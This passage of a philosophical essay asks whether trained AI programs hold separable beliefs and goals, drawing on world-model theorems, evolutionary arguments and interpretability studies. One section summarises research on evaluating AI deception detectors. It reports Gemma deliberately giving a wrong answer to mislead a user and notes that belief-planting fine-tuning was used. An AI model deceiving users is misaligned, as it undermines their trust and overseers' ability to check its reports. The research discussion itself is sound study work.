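Richens and colleagues then show how to recover P from the agent's choices. Suppose an observer wants to know how often pressing a button turns on a light. She gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways: take action a and then have the light come on at most k times in ten presses, or take action b and then have it come on more than k times in ten presses. The agent's first action shows which it is attempting. The observer repeats this with larger and larger k until the agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k".

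If the true probability of success is 0.7 and there are 10 presses, an optimal agent prefers "more than 6" successes to "at most 6", since their chances are about 65% and 35%. It prefers "at most 7" to "more than 7", since their chances are about 62% and 38%. So it switches at 7, the median number of successes. The estimation rule subtracts 0.5 from the switching point and divides by the number of presses, which gives 0.65. With 100 presses, the agent switches at 70 and the estimate is 0.695.

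A less competent agent gives a blurrier answer. If δ is 0.5, it may choose an option with as little as half the chance of the better one. With ten presses its switch can then come anywhere from 6 to 8, and the estimate can be anything from 0.55 to 0.75. The general bound on the error is:

|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and n = 101, the bound is about 0.07 for an agent that never falls short of the best, and about 0.22 for one with a failure rate of 0.9. Raising the depth to 1,001 lowers the second figure to about 0.07. An agent that usually fails at very long tasks must therefore still act on accurate information about its world, provided it has some minimum competence at all of them. However, it can be ignorant of rare events, because the error may be large compared with a small P.

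The theorem does not cover short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals that it must achieve with its next action, its choices place no limits on any of the probabilities. Such an agent needs to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to work, so it need not contain a model. If pressing the button and pulling a lever are equally likely to turn on the light, either choice is optimal, whether the light comes on always or almost never.

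They also tested a simpler version of the procedure, which uses only the agent's choices, on simulated agents in a random world of 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random activity, with ten agents for each amount of training. When the goal depth increased from 10 to 600, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.171 to 0.155 for agents with 500 steps of experience, and from 0.066 to 0.031 for agents with 10,000 steps. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked well on average.

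However, these agents had explicit models and planned with them. The experiment shows that an observer can recover an existing model without looking inside the agent, but not that a model appears in agents built without one. For those agents, the claim that they have models depends on the proof.

### A model in the choices and a model in the machine

How much the theorem supports separability depends on what "contain" means. The procedure takes the agent's policy as input, and a policy is what Russell and Subramanian would call an agent function, with the goal as part of the percept. Any two programs with the same policy therefore yield the same model. A table listing the right action for every history and goal, if a machine could hold one, would also "contain" a world model, but like the endgame table it would fail the intervention test. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have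 shown only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

Limited memory makes the gap smaller. In their simulated world, a complete model consists of 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities. If each step of a goal specifies one of the 20 states, there are 20^10, or about ten trillion, goals of depth 10. No ordinary machine can store a separate policy for each, so a program that is competent at all of them has to reuse the same information across goals. This is a good reason to expect something like a separate model, though the reused information may be built into the program's code, as with the rule for crossing an open grid.

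The theorem may also not cover a bounded-optimal program. The failure rate compares a program with the best agent that has unlimited resources, so on a slow machine even the best program may have a failure rate of 1 for long tasks, and the bound is then uninformative. The designer also grades a program on its average performance, so the best program may do well on common goals and ignore the rest. And the theorem requires an agent that sees the whole state of its world, whereas Russell and Subramanian allow percepts that reveal only part of it.

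The most important limitation for step 4 is that the agent receives its goals from outside. By definition, the agent behaves differently when given a different goal, so the theorem can't be a reason to believe that it does. The proof adds the model, which is a candidate for the agent's beliefs. The proof doesn't show what the agent would do without being given a goal, or whether it has any aim of its own. Attributing goals and beliefs together, when the observer knows neither, is a harder problem.

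Even the beliefs are limited to accurate ones, because the procedure recovers the actual probabilities, which a competent agent must act in line with. But the assistant who bought apples for someone who prefers oranges had a false belief. Richens and colleagues offer a variant for such cases. It assumes from the start that the agent has a model and is competent by that model's standards, and the same procedure then recovers the model.

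### What a good regulator has to remember

An older theorem seemed to establish more. In "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System" (1970), the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby concluded that designing a regulator requires making a model of the system. A regulator here is anything that keeps a system's outcomes steady, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room.

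Conant and Ashby's proof supports a much weaker claim, that a regulator always responds to the same state of the system in the same way if it keeps outcomes as predictable as possible and is no more complicated than necessary. They call this mapping from states to responses a model. But if one response is best in every state, a regulator that always gives that response has a model in this sense. A later post, *thoughts on the good regulator theorem*, describes the main result as correct but trivial.

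In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2021) called the original title and summary perhaps the most misleading he had seen on a mathematics paper, and proposed a repair. In his version, the regulator first observes some evidence about the system and has to store a summary of it. It receives the game it is playing, meaning which outcomes count as good, only later. If there are enough possible games, the smallest summary that allows the best choice in all of them is a probability distribution over the states of the system, given the evidence, so the regulator contains a model in the ordinary sense.

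The argument works for the same reason as the storage example. A doctor who knew she would only have to answer one question about a patient could examine him, write down "yes" or "no" and forget the rest. If she didn't know which of a hundred questions she would face, she would do better to record his condition. Limited memory therefore forces her to keep beliefs apart from goals only if she has to form the beliefs before she knows the goal.

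Wentworth's conditions are stricter than those of bounded optimality. His regulator must be optimal and minimal, whereas a bounded-optimal program may fill spare memory with anything that does no harm, including a hundred ready-made answers. His regulator also has as much time as it needs to compute the best response from its summary. Its goal comes from outside, as in the theorem of Richens and colleagues.

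In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues offer a different repair. They note that research on artificial life has produced many agents that do their tasks with no apparent model. They show that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can *interpret* it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. Their result applies far more widely than Wentworth's, but the interpretation may be trivial, and it belongs to the observer rather than the machine. It would help someone who takes the intentional stance, but not the technician, who needs a state she can edit.

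### When a program needs a goal of its own

Both theorems explain why the program should keep beliefs, but they assume that someone else supplies its goals. Philosophers and economists have asked why animals, which nobody instructs, should have goals of their own.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny gave a lopsided answer to the question in his 2003 book *Thought in a Hostile World*. As Spurrett (2015) explains in *The Natural History of Desire*, Sterelny begins with simple detection systems, such as the one that makes a cockroach run when it feels a gust of air. These work well if a single cue reliably indicates what matters. They fail if the cue is ambiguous or if another animal fakes it, as some predators do by copying the flashes of a firefly looking for a mate. Combining several cues then helps, as when reed warblers use size, colour and timing to judge whether an egg is a cuckoo's. Being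 able to respond to the same fact in several ways also helps. A state that tracks a fact from many cues, and isn't tied to any one response, is much like a belief.

Sterelny denies that the same reasoning explains desires. Signals such as thirst tend to be reliable because no organ benefits from sending the others false signals. He asks what an animal would gain by acting on a preference about drinks when it could act directly on the sensation of thirst. If drives compete, a built-in ranking can determine which one the animal acts on. He thinks explicit preferences are worth having only in special cases, such as when an animal has a very large range of possible actions or faces needs its ancestors never had.

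By the same reasoning, a robot's designer can wire a reliable battery gauge to a recharging routine and rank that routine above every other. The robot might have an excellent map and still contain no state that represents a full battery as something to achieve.

Spurrett objects that internal signals can't be perfectly reliable and that, even if they were, they wouldn't reveal how much an external thing is worth at the moment. A gauge that reads "20%" doesn't settle whether to use the slow charger nearby or the fast one across town. In a later paper, *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, Spurrett adds that beliefs aren't worth having unless something sets priorities among the available actions. This seems right almost by definition, because if a belief isn't tied to a particular response, something else has to select the response. But a fixed ranking of drives can do that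 too, so the argument shows that the agent needs some way of choosing, not that it needs a goal a technician could replace.

The philosopher Armin Schulz instead explains representations by their efficiency. *The benefits of rule following* (Schulz 2013) contrasts animals that consult an explicit representation of what they ought to do with animals that react by reflex, and argues that Sterelny hasn't fully explained when the first kind should evolve. In his later book, *Efficient Cognition*, Schulz proposes that representations remove redundancy. Without them, an animal that takes cover whenever it sees, smells or hears a predator needs a separate reflex for each cue. If it groups the cues into one representation of a predator, it needs only one link from that representation to taking cover. In one of his examples, this reduces 16 dispositions to 8. Similarly, an animal that represents its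 goal can store one general rule in place of a table of responses.

The review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that storing and combining representations also takes time and resources, and that Schulz has no common measure for comparing these demands with those of reflexes. An animal run by reflexes simply has them, and doesn't store a table or look anything up in it. The review also mentions a female cricket that finds her mate by his chirping. The placement of her sense organs steers her towards him without any internal representation, even though the task seems to call for calculation.

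These objections have less force against agent programs than against animals. A program stores its table, and its designer can count the memory and clock ticks that each design uses, then compare the designs through V. The cricket example keeps its force because her body is part of the machine, and on a machine with well-placed sensors, a very simple program may do better than any planner.

The economist Arthur Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, reaches almost the opposite result to Richens and colleagues. He considers a *bandit problem*, in which an individual repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler facing several slot machines. He shows that a utility function based on the expected number of offspring, combined with a simple rule of thumb, lets the individual adapt quickly to any distribution of payoffs. The rule involves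 no beliefs about probabilities.

Suppose an animal gets an internal reward of 3 from a fig and 1 from a leaf. It tries two trees and then keeps returning to the one with the higher average reward, without ever estimating the chance of finding a fig. If the better tree changes from year to year, this animal will do better than one with an inherited tendency to visit the tree on the left. If someone then lowers the reward for figs to zero, the animal will keep visiting the same tree until the new, lower rewards bring down the average, because the average combines what the tree provides with how rewarding that is. So the animal has a goal that can change, but no separate belief.

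Robson's converse result shows only that any rule that is optimal for every distribution must have this utility function *implicit* in its choices. The animal may have no such function inside it. Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson's evolutionary scenarios ignore relevant ideas from other work on evolution, and that including them gives a somewhat different picture of human behaviour. Browne's *The Evolution of the Human Mind*, a critical notice of Sterelny's book, opens with a passage that dismisses writing on the evolution of human cognition as "pure speculation and inventive stories". This charge is serious for a history of the mind, but it matters less here because an analysis of when separate goals are useful can be sound even if no animal acquired them for that reason.

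*Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (2012), by Rayo and Robson, makes the argument that transfers best to a designer and her program. They ask why evolution made us want food for its own sake, instead of wanting only offspring. They answer that a long evolutionary history has established that food is good for us, but only the individual can find out where the food is today. It therefore makes sense to build in the desire for food and let the individual learn where to find it. Similarly, a designer may know that a robot should keep its battery charged but not know where the chargers will be. If she makes charging a goal and lets the robot find the chargers, it will pursue something that may not be part of the score she grades it by.

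## Evidence from trained AI systems

Programmers train most modern AI systems rather than writing them line by line. They choose a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable weights, and a training procedure changes the weights until the network scores well. Conclusions about what the best program contains therefore apply to a trained network only if training has found the best program or one close to it. Researchers can look inside the network and edit it, much as the technician edited the delivery robot.

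### How close training comes to the best program

Russell and Subramanian proved one result about learning, for their simple agents that run a list of decision procedures. Their other results assume that the designer already has the procedures and knows how good each one is. In Theorem 7, a learning algorithm uses experience to pick a procedure for each possible run time from a finite set of candidates and to estimate its quality. A second algorithm then arranges the procedures in the best sequence according to those estimates.

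The learned program l can fall short of the best program for two reasons. Each learned procedure may be worse than the best candidate with the same run time, by up to ε, and each quality estimate may be wrong by up to ε_q. The theorem limits the total loss:

V(l_opt, M, **E**) − V(l, M, **E**) ≤ ε + 2ε_q

This holds with probability greater than 1 − m(δ + δ_q), where m is the number of procedures in the best program, δ is the chance that a learned procedure misses its limit, and δ_q is the chance that a quality estimate misses its limit.

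The estimation error, ε_q, counts twice in the total loss. Replacing each procedure in the best program with the learned one that has the same run time makes the program worse by at most ε. But the algorithm may underrate this new program by ε_q and overrate a rival by ε_q, and so choose a rival that is worse by 2ε_q. If ε is 0.02 and ε_q is 0.01, the total loss is at most 0.04. With three procedures and a 1% chance of each kind of failure, this guarantee holds with probability greater than 94%.

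The theorem limits the loss of score, but two programs with similar scores may contain very different components. Among the programs compared earlier for the faster machine, the best one with a planner scored 0.455 and the best one without scored 0.375. If a learner choosing among these programs loses at most 0.04, the program it learns must contain the planner. If the loss could be as much as 0.1, the program may have no planner.

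Russell and Subramanian's theorem does not guarantee that training a large neural network will produce a bounded-optimal program. The theorem assumes that the learning algorithm reliably finds nearly the best procedure for each run time, and that the run times and the distribution of deadlines are known. Training adjusts a large network's weights in many small steps and may end at a program that is worse than others the same machine could run. A trained network is therefore at best approximately bounded-optimal, and researchers have to examine the network itself to find out whether it has separable beliefs and goals.

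### Plans in a Sokoban agent

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so looking ahead helps. The network is *model-free*, meaning its designers gave it no explicit model of the world to plan with. It learned from 250 million moves and performs three rounds of internal computation before each move.

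The researchers used *probes*, simple classifiers that predict something from a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes while it runs. For each square of the grid, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it, and which way. Both did far better than probes given only the board, which suggests that the network, not the probes, had computed the answers.

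Across the board, these predictions usually join up into routes from boxes to targets. In some games, the network starts with a shorter route, drops it because it is impossible, and finds a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five moves before acting, its routes became more accurate. The agent began to solve extra puzzles when given this wait at about the same point in training as the probes began to find good routes.

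A probe can also pick up information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues edited the routes. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They then changed the activations so that the squares on the short route registered as ones the agent would never use, and the start of the long route registered as its next direction. An edit succeeded only if the agent went on to solve the level by the long route. They tested 200 levels in which the agent itself had two routes and 200 in which a box did, and compared their edits with random ones of similar size:

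| Layer edited | Agent's route, learned edit | Agent's route, random edit | Box's route, learned edit | Box's route, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits to the agent's route gave very uneven results, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points, but the learned edits did much better in every layer. This is good evidence that the routes guide what the agent does.

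These edits changed the agent's plan, but none changed its goal alone or its beliefs alone. The agent still put the boxes on the targets, and the researchers did not look for a state that would give it a different goal. An internal record that the agent will never use a certain square is also hard to classify. It predicts what the agent will do and helps make that prediction true by keeping the agent off the square. In that respect it resembles the intention of Millikan's traveller to catch her train.

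If the storage argument is right, we should expect a program like this. The Sokoban agent always has the same aim, while the walls, boxes and targets differ from level to level. It needs to track the layout, but training did not favor storing the aim in a form that anyone could replace.

### Moving the cheese

An older experiment came closer to changing a goal. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner. When it was somewhere else, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner. Three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the corner, predicted with 82.4% accuracy which it would do. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time.

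About halfway through, the network has 128 *channels*, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations laid out like the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 that tracked the position of the cheese. They replaced the activations in these channels with ones recorded in another maze, and checked the agent's most likely move at the point where the paths to the cheese and the corner divide. The move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

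The researchers then set a single activation out of 32,768, at a chosen position, to a high value. The network often walked to the corresponding part of the maze instead of to the real cheese. The edit worked better for some places than for others, and editing all 11 channels helped only slightly. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network probably also tracks the cheese in ways the researchers did not find.

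The network could still find its way between the walls, so its information about the layout seems to have survived the edit. The researchers may have changed its goal and left its beliefs alone, but the edited activation could equally well represent where the cheese is, in which case they changed a belief. In a further experiment, they subtracted from the activations the difference that the presence of cheese makes. The network then headed for the cheese less often, and in many cases behaved as though it hadn't perceived any. This fits a change of belief at least as well as a change of goal.

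The cheese channels seem to combine a goal and a belief in one representation, like the mark on the map of Millikan's bee, so editing them changed both together. The two may not be completely fused, because the network often didn't act on a mark placed far from the corner, so something else in the network helps determine whether it does.

A different training task could distinguish between the two readings. Suppose a network had to reach the cheese when a light was green and avoid it when the light was red. If moving the mark made the network approach or avoid the mark's new position, depending on the light, the mark would be functioning as a belief about where the cheese is. The researchers could then look for a second state that represented whether to seek or avoid the cheese, and try to change that state without moving the mark.

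### Planned words in language models

Language models produce text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested whether models choose a later word in advance and prepare for it. They counted an internal state as a plan only if it causes the model to produce a particular word or concept later (*forward planning*) and shapes the words in between to lead up to that word or concept (*backward planning*).

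Predicting a model's later words from its activations isn't enough to show that the model planned them. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a model that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on is perfectly predictable but needs no plan. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes information that a probe can find from information that affects what the model writes.

In one of Hanna and Ameisen's tests, a model continues the phrase "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", and to write "an" instead of "a", the model must already have chosen the noun. They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. The two smallest always wrote "a", and only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it.

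The researchers then broke the activations down into *features*, each of which ideally responds to a single concept, and found features for words such as "accountant" that were active before the article appeared. Switching these features off made models that had correctly written "an" do worse, while multiplying their activations by five helped models that had got it wrong. Neither edit had much effect when the right answer was "a", which the models tend to write anyway.

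The second edit also shows how a trained program can fall short of the best one. In the mid-sized models, strengthening features that were already there would have corrected many of the errors. Some models could calculate that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog". Training had left useful information underused, although applying the same edit to every text might do harm.

Rhyming couplets need a longer plan, because a good second line leads up to its last word. Hanna and Ameisen cite a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" controlled the rhyme, and changing that feature also changed the words before the rhyme.

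The Qwen-3 models mostly failed this test. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the rhyme set up by the first line and strengthened those for a different rhyme. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal success rate of about 60%. The earlier words of the line often changed too, but the changes didn't prepare for the new ending. With the edit in place, a model was about as likely to produce the new rhyme after the original words as after the new ones.

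In these experiments the researchers changed something like a short-term goal, and the models' knowledge of English seemed largely intact. But changing a separable goal should change the means as well as the end. It is as if the technician gave the delivery robot a new address, and the robot took a route no better suited to that address than the old route, then tried to stop at the right house. There were signs that the means changed too in ordinary prose, where strengthening the feature for a word sometimes produced a whole suitable phrase, such as "in the night", more often in larger models.

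Hanna and Ameisen did not test the reverse, changing the belief while holding the planned word fixed. That test would be hard with these features, because the "accountant" feature seems to represent the word in general, not just as something to write next.

### Ability and effort

A system that fails at a task may lack the ability to do it, or may have the ability but not direct it at the goal. A success rate alone can't distinguish the two. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way around this problem that Everitt and colleagues proposed in 2025, which is to measure goal-directedness relative to a model's capabilities. Everitt and colleagues found that goal-directedness in language models differs from performance and carries over from one task to another.

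Suppose a task has three steps and a model can do each one 90% of the time when asked separately. If the steps are independent and the model applies the same ability to the whole task, it should finish about 73% of the time. If it finishes only 50% of the time, lack of ability at the individual steps doesn't explain the difference. The model may not be fully using its abilities, but it may instead lack a separate skill of combining the steps, so the gap doesn't prove unwillingness.

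Arghal and colleagues allow for mistaken beliefs as well. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a language model, a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The share of its moves that were the best available fell from 97.3% in 7 × 7 grids to 78.7% in 15 × 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

Researchers tested whether the model's wrong moves came from misrepresenting the grid by training probes to reconstruct the map from its activations. About 70% of the squares in the reconstructed maps were correct, and the agent and the goal were usually close to their true positions. An average of 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. The moves that fit the reconstructed grid resemble the assistant's mistaken purchase of apples.

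The comparison is weaker than it looks. Averaged over the grid sizes, about 87% of the model's moves were best on the real grid and only 82.5% on the reconstructed one, so the supposed beliefs predict its behaviour less well than the facts do. The researchers improved the fit by allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal. This may reflect genuine uncertainty in the model, but it also makes it easier for any move to count as correct.

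In preliminary experiments, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with ones from a grid in which the agent or the goal square had moved. This changed the model's choices only when they edited every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text. Editing a single layer at the positions where their probes had decoded the map had no effect on those choices. So they found what look like beliefs and plans, but they did not show that either a goal or a belief could be changed without changing the other.

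In one of their behavioural tests, the model had to fetch a key to open a locked door that blocked its way to the goal. It succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of the moves that took it off the best path, 75% were towards the key.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in its instructions. The model may have had a second, weaker goal of collecting keys, or it may have had only the goal it was given and a false belief that the key would be useful. Its behaviour in these tests is compatible with both explanations.

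### Two unknowns at once

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this problem is general. Testing a tool for detecting deliberate deception by an AI system requires clear examples of systems that are deceiving people and of systems that aren't, and telling them apart requires knowing what a system believes and wants.

On one account, beliefs, desires and actions form a triad in which knowing any two often lets you predict the third. Biologists can usually assume that an animal wants food, safety or a mate, so they can infer what it believes from what it does. Nobody has a comparable list of what a language model wants, if it wants anything. Its beliefs are uncertain too, so an observer has to infer both beliefs and desires from its actions, which in an ordinary conversation consist only of text.

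Smith and colleagues describe a case involving Google's Gemma 3 27B. A user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that a correct answer will help to build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter and nothing else. Gemma often chose a wrong letter, then added that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. Perhaps it was trying to deceive the user but couldn't suppress its usual disclaimer. Smith and colleagues think Gemma was more likely compromising between refusing and obeying the instruction to answer with a letter.

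An observer can't reliably fix one of the unknowns by telling the model something, because a prompt can lead a model to play a part without changing what it believes. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen. They found it very hard to get Gemini to drop this identity, and they suspect that the prompt had changed its beliefs about itself. When a prompt instead gave Gemini an implausible role, such as a secret agent guarding documents under the White House, telling it to stop roleplaying almost always brought back its usual identity.

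Further training is another way to change a model's belief. Researchers train the model on documents set in a fictional world where a false claim is true, hoping it will accept the claim. Smith and colleagues report that this sometimes works but sometimes fails, especially when the claim is implausible. Even when it seems to work, researchers still have to check whether the model believes the claim, using the same uncertain checks as before. So this method doesn't yet provide a secure example of changing a belief while keeping the goals fixed.

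Smith and colleagues recommend varying the situation to see what a language model's behaviour depends on. They don't conclude that beliefs and goals are meaningless when applied to such models. A dog, for example, may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before, or because it wants its owner to believe that it needs to go out. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, the first, simpler explanation is more likely. In the experiment with keys, one could tell the model that there is no door and that the keys have no use. If it then stopped collecting them, a false belief would better explain why it had collected them before, though it might also have taken the remark as an instruction to stop.

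### The consequences for step 4

Step 4 requires a separable goal inside the program, and these experiments show that researchers can test whether a program has one. The Sokoban edits changed later behaviour in a specific and predictable way. But none of the experiments showed a system passing the full intervention test, so by the standard of step 4, nobody has yet shown that these systems have intentions.

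These findings don't show that the systems have no intentions. The maze network had ways of tracking cheese that the researchers never located, and GPT-OSS-20B may store its map or its goal in a form that single-layer edits can't reach. The systems were also simple or fairly small. Hanna and Ameisen note that this kind of analysis is still rare for open models with more than 8 billion weights, and they found that planning increased with model size.

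The Sokoban results could also count against step 4. If an intention is a plan that guides later action, the agent may already have one, although nobody has found a goal in it that they could replace. In that case, step 4 is mistaken in looking for intentions in a replaceable goal.

Someone who takes the intentional stance would reject step 4 for a different reason. Smith and colleagues, who take this stance, describe a chess program that often makes a certain kind of attack simply because its search keeps finding good moves of that kind. An opponent can predict these attacks and prepare for them even if no part of the program represents them. If such predictions are enough to justify attributing an aim, failing to find the aim inside the program doesn't count against the attribution.

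The Sokoban agent would be a good place for those who accept step 4 to look for a separable goal. Researchers could search its activations for a state that marks which squares are targets, change which squares it marks without changing the board, and see whether the agent pushes boxes to the newly marked squares. They would also have to rule out the possibility, which made the cheese experiment ambiguous, that the agent merely has a false belief about where the targets are. They could do this by training it on two tasks, filling the targets and keeping them clear, and looking for a state that switches it between them without changing where it registers the targets and walls.

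## Attributing beliefs and goals from behaviour alone

Failing to find a separable goal in a trained network counts against attributing intentions to it only if an intention must be part of the program. Daniel Dennett held that beliefs and desires are instead patterns in a system's behaviour, which an observer can find without looking inside the system. If he was right, step 4 of the reduction argument is false, and a bounded-optimal program may have intentions whatever its code contains.

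### Three ways to predict a robot

Dennett's essay "True Believers" describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) illustrates them with a housekeeping robot. Someone who takes the *physical stance* predicts the robot's movements from its parts and the laws of physics. On the *design stance*, she ignores the physical details and assumes the robot will work as its makers intended, so she expects it to vacuum when she presses the vacuum button. On the *intentional stance*, she treats the robot as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe, given what it has been able to sense, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. Then she predicts it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. If it has detected mud in the hall and its purpose is to keep the floors clean, she expects it to go to the hall.

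Dennett regards beliefs as objective because whether predictions based on attributed beliefs come true doesn't depend on the observer's taste. But he also thinks that only the success of these predictions can confirm that a belief exists, so nobody has to locate it in a robot's memory.

In a later essay, "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett argues that data contain a real pattern if one can describe them more briefly than by listing every item, even if the description needs some corrections. He illustrates this with a picture of black and white bars with varying amounts of noise. If the picture has 900 dots, a full listing takes 900 bits. When noise has flipped 1% of the dots, one can describe the bars in a few bits and list the exceptions in about 73 more, using an efficient code. At 25%, the exceptions take about 730 bits, so describing the bars still saves space. At 50%, the exceptions take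 all 900 bits, and the pattern is gone. In the same way, "it wants to win" can be a good description of a chess program that sometimes blunders, as long as the description and a list of the blunders are together shorter than a list of all its moves.

On this view, Block's table wants a visit from the nephew as much as a real aunt would. A defender of the reduction argument loses step 4 but may accept this, because intentions of this kind add no hidden fact to the behaviour. They do add something to V, since an observer taking the intentional stance would distinguish the two programs that tied for the best score when the deadline was uncertain. She would say that the classifier alone gambles on having enough time, while the reflex followed by the classifier secures a rough answer before trying for a better one.

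### How rational is the agent supposed to be?

Taking the intentional stance means assuming that the agent is rational, but a bounded-optimal program can make mistakes. The stance is therefore least reliable when hardware limits most affect the program's behaviour.

In *Belief and Bounded Rationality*, the philosopher Jago accepts Dennett's general approach but argues that it attributes too many beliefs to any limited agent. If people were perfectly rational, a first-year student who wanted to answer a logic exam correctly would get full marks. A mathematician who accepted the axioms of a theory would already believe all its theorems, so no proof could surprise her.

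Dennett answered that one starts with perfect rationality and "revises downward as circumstances dictate". Jago asks how to do this in practice. One possibility comes from the logician Jaakko Hintikka, who measured competence by how many nested quantifiers, such as "every" and "some", a person can handle. Someone at level 2 could reason reliably about "everyone has read some book", but might make mistakes about "everyone has read some book that every critic hates", which has three.

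Jago's first objection is that this person would still believe every truth that depends only on words like "and", "or" and "not", however long it was. The second is that nobody is equally competent at everything. A mathematician who has spent months on one theorem will have followed much longer chains of reasoning about it than about anything else, and may still miss a simple corollary. The second objection also applies if we instead revise downwards by dropping the beliefs that require the longest chains of inference.

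He proposes instead that the observer start with what the agent has asserted or plainly perceived, then add whatever the agent could infer in a limited number of steps, leaving out irrelevant inferences. To explain why a woman took an umbrella, the observer need only suppose that she saw black clouds, associates them with rain, and knows what umbrellas are for, not that she believes every logical truth.

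A limit on the number of inference steps suits a machine with a clock. If each inference takes half a second and the deadline is 3 seconds away, the program can make at most six. But the observer must also know what counts as one step. For an AI system, Jago recommends using the system's actual rules of inference, which behaviour alone may not reveal. A program that looks up its answers in a table has no such rules, so the limit of six inferences does not apply to it. Jago's remedy thus improves the intentional stance by adding information, or at least an assumption, about how the agent works.

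### Attributing a goal and a world together

Another approach keeps the assumption that the agent does the best it can, but defines "best" precisely. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) develop a mathematical framework along these lines, inspired by Dennett but not meant to capture everything he had in mind. They give the proofs in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025).

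McGregor and colleagues describe a system's behaviour as a *transducer*. A transducer produces an output according to a probability distribution, then receives an input and turns into another transducer, which may depend on both the output and the input. A transducer that takes in percepts and produces actions is a *policy*. A policy is much like Russell and Subramanian's agent function, except that it can be random and is described one step at a time. McGregor and colleagues assume the observer knows the whole policy, including how the system would respond to inputs it never receives.

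The policy interacts with a *teleo-environment*, a second transducer that takes the system's actions as input and outputs the system's percepts. At each step it also outputs either "success" or "nothing", a signal the system can't see. The agent's supposed goal is to trigger "success" at least once. If no other policy has a higher chance of doing so, the observer may attribute that teleo-environment to the system. McGregor and colleagues call this attribution *permissible*, meaning that the system behaves as an ideally rational agent would if it had that goal and believed it was in that environment, which may be quite different from the real one.

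An assistant buys apples for a woman who prefers oranges. We could attribute to the assistant the belief that she likes apples and the goal of pleasing her. We could also attribute the belief that she likes oranges and the goal of having apples in the house. The assistant's behaviour is the same whether he means well but is mistaken about what she likes, or knows what she likes and doesn't care.

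Knowing the whole policy helps a little. Suppose the assistant would switch to oranges if she told it she preferred them. The second attribution would then have to use a clumsier goal, such as having apples in the house unless she has asked for oranges. That goal is still permissible, because clumsiness doesn't affect whether a goal is permissible.

A teleo-environment therefore doesn't provide the separable beliefs and goals that step 4 requires. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that the goal and environment it combines are hard to separate, so an observer who considers a different goal for the agent must also consider different beliefs about the world.

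### Every program passes

They report that every system has at least one permissible attribution. In a world where success is impossible, every policy has the same zero chance of success, so every policy is optimal. An observer may therefore attribute belief in such a world to any system, including a chess champion, a thermostat or a stone.

One response is to require that the attribution make the system's policy the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues prove that this is possible for exactly the deterministic policies. One can treat a random policy as a mixture of other policies. Its chance of success is then a weighted average of theirs, so at least one of them is at least as likely to succeed.

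For a deterministic policy, they construct a test world. At every step the world produces a random percept and has a 3/4 chance of producing success, but once a system departs from the policy, it can no longer succeed. A system that follows the policy is certain to succeed eventually, and any other has some chance of failing, so the policy is the unique optimum. Suppose there are two equally likely percepts and a rival policy differs only in its second action, and only after one of them. The rival fails if the first step brings that percept without success (probability 1/8) and the second step brings no success either (1/4), so its chance of success is 31/32.

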